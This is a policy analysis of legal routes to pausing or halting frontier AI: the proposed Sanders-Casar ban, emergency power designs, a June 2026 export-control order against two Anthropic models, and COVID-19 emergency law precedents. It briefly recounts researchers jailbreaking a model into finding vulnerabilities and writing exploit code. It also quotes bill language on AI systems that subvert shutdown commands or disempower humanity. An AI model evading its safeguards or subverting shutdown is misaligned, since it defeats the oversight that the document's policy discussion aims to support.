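Sanders and Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the act would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set up safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The act would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

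*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the legislation, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The first definition is very loose because it doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. Read broadly, it might already include products on sale, and the new agency would have to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

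The two documents also differ on systems that subvert shutdown commands. The press release includes them in the ban. The summary classifies subverting shutdown as a dangerous capability whose removal the agency would supervise, which implies that the developer could keep the system afterward.

Neither document defines "advanced AI development," by a computing threshold or otherwise, so it is unclear how many developers would have to stop. A person who violated or tried to evade the pause or the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty." The summary doesn't define this informal term for forced dissolution.

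The pause would end only when the government is ready, and it has no end date. Congress would have to fund the agency, which would have to hire experts and write rules for a field that changes every few months. The Energy Department badly missed its deadline for a much simpler rule on grid emergencies. An administration hostile to AI could prolong the pause by never finishing the rules, and a friendly one could end it quickly by writing weak rules.

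### The three designs compared

The first column describes the Center's 2024 version, whose emergency procedure is the better documented of the two.

| Part | Center for AI Policy | Kennedy | Sanders and Casar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An AI-related national security risk | None in law | None; the pause starts with the law |
| Decider | Administrator first, then the President; Congress after a year | The company | Congress, once |
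| Finding | A judgment that the risk exists; no past incident needed | None | None |
| Permitted measures | Almost anything, including stopping training and seizing weights | Shutting down the company's own system | A pause on advanced development; a ban on superintelligence |
| Duration | Two months without the President, according to the Center; up to a year with a declaration | As long as the company chooses | Until the agency has rules and a review process |
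| Review | Courts, with limits on challenges to stricter rules | No government order to review | Not set out in the summary |
| Restarting | Permit requirements still apply after the emergency | The company's choice | Compliance with the new rules |

The Center's design is the most flexible and handles restarting best, because the developer of a dangerous model would still need permits to train or deploy it after an emergency order lapsed. But Congress would have to create a whole licensing system to get the emergency power, and trust officials with very broad authority.

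Kennedy's design is the hardest for a government to abuse, and it leaves the decision to the engineers who know the system best and can act fastest. But the company would bear all the losses from stopping, including any customers who left for a rival that kept going, while the public would bear much of the harm if the company carried on. The switch would be useful under any of these designs, because a government order to shut a system down achieves little if the developer has no reliable way to obey it.

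Sanders and Casar's pause would not depend on anyone detecting a danger. It would cover the secret, well-behaved research project that H.R. 9917 misses, as long as the project counted as advanced development. But the country would give up the benefits of new models from the first day, whether or not the danger was real, and developers abroad could continue until the United States reached agreements with their governments. The case for a standby power instead of this pause depends mostly on whether the warning signs would be clear enough, and come early enough, for anyone to act on them.

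A standby power would still be needed after a successful pause, because once development resumed, a model could pass the agency's review and still turn out to be dangerous. According to the sponsors' summary, the agency would monitor systems and supervise both the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of superintelligence, but the summary describes no emergency procedure for stopping a model the agency has already approved.

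## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models and other existing federal powers

The federal government has already taken two frontier AI models off the market without any of the laws proposed above. In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, to two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer worldwide. Congress may not need to write a standby power if officials can improvise a halt in an afternoon, but that depends on what the order stopped and how far the other existing powers reach.

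### What happened in June 2026

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. Gold (2026) reports in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* that the order asks companies to show the government any model with advanced cyber capabilities up to 30 days before other partners get it. Sharing is voluntary. Perez points out that section 3(c) expressly states that the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing new models. Anthropic therefore needed no permission when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9.

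Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 was the public version and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and block the answers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense.

Amazon researchers then used a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Accounts differ on what happened after the government learned of their report. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He called the export control a reluctant last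 resort.

Anthropic received the order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. The order barred foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to the two models and kept its other models available.

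The public learned the government's reasons in stages. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the company understood the jailbreak to be the cause. Reporters obtained the letter a few days later and found a different reason. Lutnick had written that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Gizmodo found no mention of cybersecurity in the letter. The two reasons are compatible, since a foreign intelligence service would want a model that finds software flaws. But a company can't fix the problem quickly if it has to guess which danger the government is worried about.

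Anthropic made two main objections. First, it said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws shown in the demonstration were minor and already known. It later tested other models on the same material and reported that many less capable ones could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself during a dispute over its own product, though it adds that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Second, it argued that no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so a government that recalled models over narrow ones would stop nearly all new releases.

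Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on June 18. One of them was Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), they asked what evidence the department had, whether it had tested rival models against the same standard, whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and who would decide when to restore access. A standby law would specify in advance who makes that decision.

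The models came back in stages. On June 26, Lutnick lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his explanation that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on future releases. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first, which makes sense if the worry was about who was using the model. Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. The department ended the controls on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), and Fable 5 was available again on July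 1.

In its final letter, the government reserved the right to reimpose the requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments," according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

### How an export rule became a general shutdown

Export controls normally apply to things that leave the country. Three features of the system turned them into a worldwide off switch.

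Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States is treated as if it had exported the technology to that person's country. Commerce can therefore regulate such a release even when it happens within an office in San Francisco.

Commerce can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that a general rule would need. Commerce had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

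The order allowed Americans to keep using Fable 5, but Anthropic could not keep serving them because it had not already verified every customer's nationality. If it had, the order would have been only a partial restriction. A developer that builds a verification system now would be much less exposed to a similar order, so this approach may not work as well again.

The same features explain why the order did not stop training. A license requirement applies to transfers. When American employees train a model on computers in the United States, nothing goes abroad and no foreign person receives anything. The order also named two finished models, so Anthropic remained free to build their successors, and it trained the new classifier while the order was in force. Of the four kinds of halt, the June order was a halt of public access. It restricted internal use only by barring Anthropic's foreign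 staff from the models, and Lutnick exempted them for Mythos 5 after two weeks.

### Export controls

The order cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under that act, allows the Commerce Department to require a license when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will go to military intelligence users in certain countries. The department can therefore respond to a risk of foreign diversion by requiring a license for exports, which it may then refuse to grant.

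The authority is doubtful even for cutting off foreign users. Commerce had long told companies that using software over the internet is not an export, as long as the customer never receives the underlying technology. Mayer Brown lists three advisory opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the department's website. A Fable 5 user receives answers to questions but never the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a comparison with ordinary software, noting that the deemed export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from it to the controlled source code.

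The government's best reply is that access to a model amounts to release if it allows copying through distillation, in which someone asks the model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But distillation is similar to reconstructing source code from object code. If the chance of that reconstruction doesn't turn object code into a controlled release, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should do so for a model.

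Rozenshtein considers a different theory, that some individual answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and an answer explaining how to build a cyberweapon might qualify. This theory is more promising for the government, but it would justify controlling only dangerous answers, and the June order covered the whole model, including harmless uses such as help with spreadsheets. To defend a ban that broad, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to catch dangerous answers.

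A bill meant to close this gap also weakens the government's position. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. As Mayer Brown observes, the bill suggests that lawmakers think the department lacks this power today.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, raised some of these points in a lawsuit filed on June 23. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked a federal court in Washington to throw out the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was integral to its platform. The department dropped the controls a week later, which removed most of what Legion had asked the court to undo.

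The main weakness of using export controls to halt domestic development is that nothing is exported. The closest they could come to a training halt would be a strict control on the weights, which are plainly technology. This would bar the foreign researchers on whom American laboratories depend from working with them. That would slow a company down, but Rozenshtein warns that it could also lock out the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government. A company with enough American engineers could carry on.

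### IEEPA and the tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the President's main tool for economic sanctions. To use it, the President must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes largely from outside the United States, and declare a national emergency over it. The President may then block, regulate, prevent or prohibit many kinds of dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest.

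Those verbs are strong enough for a halt, but the threat must also be foreign. If Chinese agents were about to steal a model's weights, the President could plausibly declare an emergency and restrict dealings connected with the theft. But if an American company with American staff were using its own model to start an intelligence explosion, the danger would arise at home. Government lawyers might point out that foreign investors own part of the company, so a foreign national has an "interest" in its property. That may satisfy the condition about property, but it would not make the threat foreign.

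IEEPA also has an exception for "informational materials," which Congress added to protect the free exchange of ideas. The exception arguably covers a model that produces text, or at least the model's answers, and Legion made this argument in its complaint. Partly for this reason, Harvard Law Review describes IEEPA as a weaker basis for the June order than the export rules, although IEEPA sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services. The exception would matter less for a training halt, since no one is getting information from an unfinished model yet.

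In February 2026, less than four months before the Anthropic order, the Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The government relied on IEEPA's power to "regulate" importation. Six justices held that the act does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned for the majority that a tariff is a tax, that IEEPA's list of powers never mentions taxes or duties, and that the government couldn't name any other law in which a power to regulate included a power to tax.

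The six disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Roberts, joined by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, thought that the doctrine applied and that emergency statutes are not exempt from it. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought that an ordinary reading of the text was enough. Only three justices said that emergency laws are subject to the doctrine, so that view is not a holding of the case.

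The ruling's implications for AI depend on the kind of halt the government wants. An order to stop serving customers in a hostile country would be much easier to defend in court than the tariffs were, because the statute includes the words "prevent" and "prohibit" and the majority cited prohibiting transactions as an example of what IEEPA allows. Roberts's group also stressed that the power to tax belongs to Congress alone in peacetime, whereas the President has some constitutional authority in foreign affairs. A judge could uphold a restriction on foreign access without contradicting *Learning Resources*.

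A domestic training halt under IEEPA would probably fail in court. The government lost the tariff case because the statute's words didn't grant the power it claimed. To defend a training halt, it would have to persuade the Court to disregard the statute's explicit requirement of a threat from abroad. Roberts and the justices who joined him also weighed against the tariffs the fact that no President had used IEEPA that way in half a century, and no President has used it to stop American companies from doing research at home. The same reasoning would count against an expansive reading of the export laws. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described even the June order as an unprecedented use of those laws.

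### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 is older and sounds more drastic. According to Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat*, it lets the President close radio stations, including mobile phone networks, and "any facility or station for wire communications," which would include telephone and internet networks.

Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet* quotes Jessica Rosenworcel, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission, on how the triggers differ for wireless and wire communications. The President need only proclaim a public peril, a disaster or some other national emergency to use the wireless power, but must proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States to use the wire power. Both powers are in the US Code's *War powers of President*, which doesn't require advance notice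 to Congress in either case.

Nobody has directly applied section 706 to the internet, though a 2010 Senate report concluded that it would let the President take over wire networks. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, scholars have debated the section as an internet "kill switch" like the one Egypt's government used against protesters.

Section 706 is a weak basis for halting AI development mainly because it covers communication rather than the computing done in a data center. Closing the network lines into a building would cut off customers and remote staff, and might disrupt a training run spread over several sites if the machines needed those lines to communicate. A run inside one building could continue. Another part of the section gives the President emergency power over the rules for devices "capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations." Read literally, that phrase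 covers every computer, but changing the communications rules for a device isn't the same as forbidding the work it does. Section 706 is also poorly suited to a dispute with one laboratory, because the President would first have to announce a threat of war, and closing the lines would disconnect hospitals and banks that share them.

### Presidential power without a statute

If no statute can be used to halt development, a President might order the halt anyway and rely on the Constitution. The Constitution doesn't define when a President may do this or which acts are permitted. The President would decide whether the danger is grave enough, and the courts could later disagree.

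The steel seizure case of 1952, *Youngstown*, is the main obstacle. Judges usually apply the framework in Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. It holds that a President's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, weakest when the action goes against Congress's will, and uncertain, in a "zone of twilight," when Congress has been silent. Truman lost partly because Congress had considered and rejected a similar seizure power for presidents five years earlier.

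AI is in the twilight zone because Congress has passed no law allowing or forbidding a halt. Proposing a standby power therefore carries a risk for its supporters. If Congress took up a bill like H.R. 9917 and clearly voted it down, a later President who acted alone would be in a worse legal position than if nobody had proposed it. A bill that dies in committee is much weaker evidence of what Congress wants.

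The President's case would be strongest during an actual attack. If an AI system were disabling the power grid, few judges would block an order to cut it off. The case would be far weaker against a company that was training a model lawfully and had hurt no one. In *Learning Resources*, Roberts quoted Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies," which suggests that at least some current justices would closely examine a President's claim of a danger that no one else could see.

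These four routes are not the only conceivable ones. The Defense Production Act is another law that a President might try.

### Are the existing powers enough?

There is a respectable case that existing federal powers are enough. In June the government acted three days after the two Anthropic models were released, and they were offline that evening. The government got a stronger safeguard and restored access in under three weeks. Later that month, as Perez recounts, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest but without an order. Large AI companies want government contracts and good relations with regulators, so officials may rarely need perfect legal authority. Mayer Brown also notes that Commerce could make its approach more regular by publishing technical criteria for the models that concern it, using an existing holding category for new technologies.

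But both cases depended on cooperation. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding, but it obeyed and negotiated, and a customer sued rather than Anthropic. A company can survive losing one product for nineteen days. If it were told to stop training indefinitely while it believed it was ahead of every rival, it would have far more reason to fight and, under the law described above, a good chance of winning. A judge might block a necessary order within days, or an unlawful order might stay in force for months. The Supreme Court, for example, ruled on the tariffs roughly a year after the President began imposing them.

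When the government improvises emergency powers, it is also hard to tell whether an order is meant to protect the public or punish a company. Earlier in 2026, after a dispute over the military's use of Anthropic's models, the administration had declared the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. In the lawsuit over that decision, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described the government's supporting record as "slim." When the June order arrived, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with the company, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other developers. None of this proves that officials issued the June order for some purpose other than security. Sacks's account,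 if accurate, is a good reason to act. But the government never published a finding that outsiders could check, and an honest emergency order is very difficult to defend without one.

On balance, the case for improvising with existing powers is the weaker one. Existing law lets the government quickly interrupt foreign access to a finished model, though its authority to do so is contestable, and gives it almost no lawful way to stop domestic training. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress must supply standards and a process if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for something similar, a government power to block deployment of models that outside assessors found too dangerous, with protection against political favoritism. That power would apply to deployment, so, like H.R. 9917, it would do little about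 a model that a company trained and kept to itself.

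## Pandemic emergency laws and how they performed in COVID-19

An epidemic can grow faster than a legislature can respond, so American lawmakers wrote standby powers for disease long before COVID-19. In 2020 officials used nearly all of these powers together, in what was probably the biggest test American standby laws have ever had. Every state declared an emergency, and CSG Midwest's *Capital Closeup* (2021) noted that this was the first time all fifty had been under emergency orders at once.

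### The laws in place before 2020

*Following the Science?*, a study of governors' stay-at-home orders, explains that states have the main responsibility for public health, under the general police powers the Tenth Amendment leaves to them. The federal government's health powers come mostly from its authority over interstate and foreign commerce. State law is the closer precedent for an AI halt order because governors can close businesses and keep people at home, while federal emergency laws in practice mainly release money and relax rules.

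| Law | Trigger | Decider | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Health Service Act, section 319 | A public health emergency, which the section does not define | Secretary of Health and Human Services | 90 days, renewable without limit |
| Public Health Service Act, section 361 | A need to stop disease entering the country or crossing state lines | The same Secretary, through the CDC | No fixed limit |
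| PREP Act | A present or possible future public health emergency | The same Secretary | Until a date the Secretary chooses |
| Stafford Act | An event for which states need federal help | The President, usually when a governor asks | An "incident period" set by the federal disaster agency |
| Model State Emergency Health Powers Act | A present or imminent health threat likely to harm a large number of people | The governor | 30 days, renewable; the legislature can end it sooner |

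Section 319 makes it easy to declare a public health emergency. According to *A Public Health Emergency Declaration*, a page from the federal health department's preparedness office, the Secretary may determine that a disease "presents a public health emergency" or that one "otherwise exists." The Secretary must notify Congress within 48 hours but doesn't need its approval. The U.S. Code also allows renewal on "the same or additional facts," so an emergency can continue even if nothing new has happened.

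The determination lets the department make grants, sign contracts and investigate the disease. It also makes powers in other laws available. ASTHO's *Public Health Service Act, Section 319* (2012), a fact sheet from the association of state health officials, lists waivers of rules for Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs. Those waivers require both the determination and a presidential declaration.

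The department can make regulations under Section 361 without declaring an emergency, so the section is not strictly a standby power. But the department's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may quarantine people only for diseases on a list that the President sets. Since 2014 the list has included severe acute respiratory syndromes that could cause a pandemic, a category that already covered COVID-19 when it emerged. A trigger for AI emergency powers would probably also last longer if it described a danger's effects instead of listing known dangers.

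The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services limit the liability of companies and health workers for losses relating to tests, treatments and vaccines (Congressional Research Service, *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 2*, 2025). Under the Stafford Act, the general disaster law, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) pays for much of a state's response.

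Many state laws drew on the Model State Emergency Health Powers Act. The CDC and a center run by Georgetown and Johns Hopkins universities prepared this template after the terrorist attacks of 2001 and released it to legislatures that December. It allowed officials to close buildings, ration supplies and quarantine people once a governor had declared an emergency. Critics immediately objected that it gave the public too little protection from abuse, but by August 2011 forty states had passed some version of it.

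### From the first case to the first orders

Tests confirmed the first US case on January 20, 2020, according to *Ending of the COVID-19 Related Public and National Health Emergency Declarations*, an article on the emergency's effects in Tennessee. Eleven days later, on January 31, Health Secretary Alex Azar declared a public health emergency and backdated it to January 27. The CDC also quarantined 195 evacuees from Wuhan, China, on January 31, in the first federal quarantine for more than fifty years.

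President Trump declared emergencies under the Stafford Act and the National Emergencies Act, the general law on presidential emergencies, on March 13, 2020, six weeks after the health secretary declared a public health emergency. Only then could hospitals get the waivers that let them treat Medicare patients in converted buildings. The delay probably did hospitals little harm, because they had few known COVID-19 patients in February. In an AI emergency that unfolded over days, a second declaration that took six weeks would come too late.

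The liability shield applied retroactively. Mezher (2020), in *HHS Provides Liability Shield for Coronavirus Countermeasures*, reported Azar's declaration on March 13, but the immunity began on February 4, according to the law firm Troutman's *HHS Provides Liability Immunity for Coronavirus Countermeasures*. This helped companies that had started work before the declaration. An AI law could also apply retroactively, to protect a developer that voluntarily shut down a dangerous model before any order arrived.

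Governors quickly used their strongest powers. *Following the Science?* reports that 42 of the 50 issued stay-at-home orders within 19 days of one another. Writing new law took longer. The New York State Bar Association appointed a task force on the pandemic's legal issues in early March 2020. According to *Protecting the Public's Health in Pandemics*, the group "worked feverishly" but did not finish a first draft until May or its final report until November. Members of the wider bar disagreed about proposals to limit executive power and about the burden on civil liberties.

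Legislatures can pass laws quickly when they have to. *United States Congressional COVID-19 Legislation* (Dowling, Terry and colleagues, 2020) counts four federal relief bills by August 2020. But relief bills mostly spend money, and in a crisis it is easier to agree on spending than on who may close a business. Congress had to pass these bills partly because it had for years put almost nothing into its standby Public Health Emergency Fund, which the Secretary can use only after a declaration (U.S. Code, 2010).

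### Where legal authority was not enough

Officials had the authority to act in February 2020, but they did not know where the virus was. On February 4 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used an emergency power to authorize a test designed by the CDC, but many state laboratories then found that the kits did not work properly. Some university and hospital laboratories could make their own tests, but the emergency declaration meant they needed FDA authorization, which the agency did not normally require for tests that laboratories developed for their own use. The emergency rules slowed testing for most of the month. On February 29, the FDA let these laboratories start testing before they received authorization.

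Supplies and data were also inadequate. The federal government had not rebuilt its stockpile of respirators after the 2009 flu pandemic, and declaring an emergency could not produce more immediately. National figures were so patchy that journalists and volunteers set up the COVID Tracking Project to add up the states' reports.

Specialists understood the general problem before COVID-19. *Promoting public health legal preparedness for emergencies*, a review from the time of the West African Ebola epidemic, describes an American model in which law is only one of four components of legal preparedness. The others include trained people and good information.

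An AI halt would need a working test too. Officials would need a way to measure what an unreleased model can do, staff who can interpret the results, and a way to check that a training run has stopped. The published draft of H.R. 9917 provides for audits after an order but no regular testing before one. The FDA's mistake also suggests that the law should let independent researchers keep working on a suspect model under secure conditions. An emergency order that froze all access could shut out the researchers best placed to find out whether the danger was real.

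### Short-term powers in a long emergency

Azar and his successor renewed the public health emergency thirteen times, and it ended on May 11, 2023, after more than three years. President Biden's administration had planned to end the national emergency on the same date, after a "wind-down" period, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). The House voted on January 31 and February 1 to end both declarations sooner, and Congress ended the national emergency a month early, on April 10. The liability shield has lasted longest, since HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024) extended it to December 31, 2029.

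All the state emergencies had ended by May 22, 2023, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *State Emergency Declarations* (2023). Time limits in state law did not necessarily keep them short. The National Conference of State Legislatures' *Legislative Oversight of Emergency Executive Powers* shows limits ranging from five days to six months, but governors in some states can renew their own orders, and some states have no limit.

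Repeated renewal can be confusing as well as undemocratic. *Emergency powers, anti‐corruption, and policy failures during the COVID‐19 pandemic*, a case study of Puerto Rico, found that the governor extended or modified the emergency 22 times between March 12 and December 31, 2020. She also issued 48 executive orders on the pandemic. Her successor then issued orders that contradicted hers and sometimes his own. The study attributes an increase in cases to this confusion, but a study of one territory can't easily separate the effect of bad orders from other causes.

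North Carolina's governor had lifted all statewide restrictions on the general public by the end of July 2021 but kept his emergency powers. *An evaluation of North Carolina science advice on COVID-19 pandemic response* reports that Republican legislators thought such powers were meant for acute events such as hurricanes. They had a point, because a governor needs to act alone when a storm is a day away and the legislature can't meet in time. The case for letting one person decide is much weaker after several months, when the legislature has had time to meet.

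An AI halt would quite likely become a long emergency too, and the CDC's treatment of cruise ships is a useful precedent for ending it. In March 2020 the CDC used section 361 to stop the ships from sailing. In October it replaced the ban with conditions for restarting, which included onboard equipment for COVID-19 testing and trial voyages without paying passengers. Those conditions gave the companies something to work toward, but the CDC issued them more than seven months after the halt began. The AI law that Perez proposes would avoid that delay by putting the restart conditions in the halt order, though the first version of them might have to be provisional.

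Delaware similarly already requires a governor's emergency order to explain what would make it possible to end the emergency, according to Delaware Public Media's *Gov. Meyer vetoes limit to governor's emergency orders* (2026). But the governor can renew an order every 30 days, with no limit on renewals. In 2026 the legislature voted unanimously to cap orders at 180 days, after which lawmakers could end, amend or extend them. Governor Matt Meyer vetoed the bill on September 30. He argued that it would cause a constitutional standoff in a crisis, and that it wrongly let lawmakers act by concurrent resolution, which does not need a governor's signature.

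Congress faces the same obstacle. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, it has not been able to cancel an executive action by a resolution that never goes to the President. To end an AI halt early over the President's objection, it would need a two-thirds majority in both houses. A halt that expires unless Congress votes to extend it avoids this problem, because the President cannot prolong it with a veto.

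### The laws that cut the powers back

State legislators began restricting emergency health powers during the pandemic. *Trends in US State Public Health Emergency Laws, 2021–2022* (Center for Public Health Law Research, 2023) covers 1,531 public health emergency bills that state legislators introduced between January 1, 2021 and May 20, 2022. Of these, 191 became law, in 43 states and the District of Columbia. Most of the new laws regulated particular measures, such as mask mandates or vaccine requirements.

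The Center for Public Health Law Research (2023) counted 65 laws in 25 states that limited emergency authority and 17 laws in 12 states that strengthened public health powers. The push to limit authority then slowed but did not reverse. *Recent State Legislative Attempts to Restructure Public Health Authority* (Huang Briggs, Platt and Zellers, 2024) found 12 more laws limiting authority and 4 strengthening it by October 2023.

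Other counts differ widely because they measure different things. Ballotpedia's *Changes to state emergency power laws* found that only nine states had increased legislative oversight of governors' emergency powers by December 2023. A Washington Post analysis, quoted in *Restrictions on state public health authorities* (2023) on the blog Marginal Revolution, found that at least thirty had limited public health authority of any kind. The count of 25 states is the most useful for judging standby powers, though it only runs to May 2022.

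Some of the new limits are severe. Network for Public Health Law's *Public Health Authority* describes a Florida law under which a local emergency order expires after seven days unless the local governing body votes to extend it. No order can last more than 42 days in total, and officials can't replace an expired order with a similar one for the same emergency. Ohio's legislature gained the power to rescind health department orders on its own. NPR's *Weakened public health powers raise outbreak risks* (2026) counted at least 15 laws in 11 states that restrict the declaration of a health emergency itself.

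Partisanship explains part of this. KFF Health News' *Underfunded and Under Threat* traced dozens of state bills to a template from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group backed by corporations. *Reasons for Turnover of Kansas Public Health Officials during the COVID-19 Pandemic* draws on interviews with local health officials who had left their posts. One thought the Republican legislature "really wanted to punish the governor," a Democrat, and that public health "got caught in the middle." Officials who quit are likely among the most disillusioned, so their view may not be typical.

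But Delaware's legislature had a Democratic majority and voted unanimously, which suggests that some objections were about how governors had used their powers. State Representative Bryan Shupe, a Republican, complained that emergency orders had kept small local shops closed while Walmart and Home Depot stayed open. Courts also ruled against some of the more ambitious uses of emergency health law.

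Experts disagree about whether the new limits do harm. Georges Benjamin, head of the American Public Health Association, told NPR he was worried that many officials would "have their hands tied" in the next outbreak. James Hodge, who directs a public health law center at Arizona State University, welcomed more accountability for the most restrictive measures. Moran-McCabe and Baumle (2022), in *Sentinel Surveillance of Emerging Laws Limiting Public Health Emergency Orders*, found no evaluations of how such laws affected health, and noted that research on the COVID-19 measures themselves was too weak to show precisely which had worked.

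This uncertainty would be a serious political problem for an AI halt. If officials stopped a training run and no disaster followed, nobody could easily tell whether they had prevented one or panicked. The company would have lost a lot of money, and Congress might weaken or repeal the power before the country really needed it. The backlash could be smaller than after COVID-19, because a halt on one company's research would not close churches or restaurants. But it could be better funded, because AI companies can afford many more lobbyists than small shopkeepers can.

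Supporters of a standby power therefore have a selfish reason to want strict limits on it. Moran-McCabe and Baumle recommend principles from the legal scholar Lindsay Wiley that include publicly stated reasons, renewable time limits and a response scaled to the danger. Postell's survey of state emergency powers goes further and proposes a sunset for the emergency statutes themselves, so that legislators do not leave old laws in place for dangers nobody foresaw when the laws were passed. A sunset would suit a fast-changing technology like AI, but the power could lapse during a quiet year or after a false alarm, when few members of Congress would want to vote for it again.

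## Court rulings against stretched COVID-19 powers

Landlords, employers and churches could challenge emergency health orders in court right away, while state legislators who disliked the orders needed votes to change the law. Most challenges to COVID-19 orders failed, especially early in the pandemic. The successful ones are more useful to anyone drafting a halt power for AI, because they show where such a power is legally vulnerable. In the cases below, the majorities objected to what officials had done about the virus, without doubting that it was dangerous. A company fighting an AI halt would probably dispute the danger as well, which would make the halt harder to defend than these orders were.

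### Orders that went further than the statute

Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act authorizes regulations that officials judge "necessary" to stop disease from crossing state lines. Its next sentence gives examples, including inspection, fumigation, pest extermination and the destruction of contaminated animals, and ends with "other measures." Before COVID-19, officials had used the section mostly for quarantines and for bans on animals that spread disease, such as a 1975 ban on small turtles that carried salmonella.

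In September 2020 the CDC used it to ban evictions of tenants who couldn't pay their rent, reasoning that some of them would move to another state and spread the virus there. Congress had passed a narrower ban that March and let it expire in July. The CDC's ban covered all rental housing in the country and carried penalties of up to $250,000 and a year in jail. Congress extended it once, for a month, and the CDC extended it three times. Three days after it lapsed on July 31, 2021, the CDC imposed a slightly narrower one.

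In August 2021, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ended the eviction ban in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*. They reasoned that the measures listed in section 361 all target the disease itself, while evictions spread infection between states only indirectly. They also relied on the major questions doctrine, because at least 6 million tenants were at risk of eviction and Congress had spent nearly $50 billion on rental assistance. They asked whether section 361, if it allowed the ban, would also let the CDC order free grocery deliveries for the sick.

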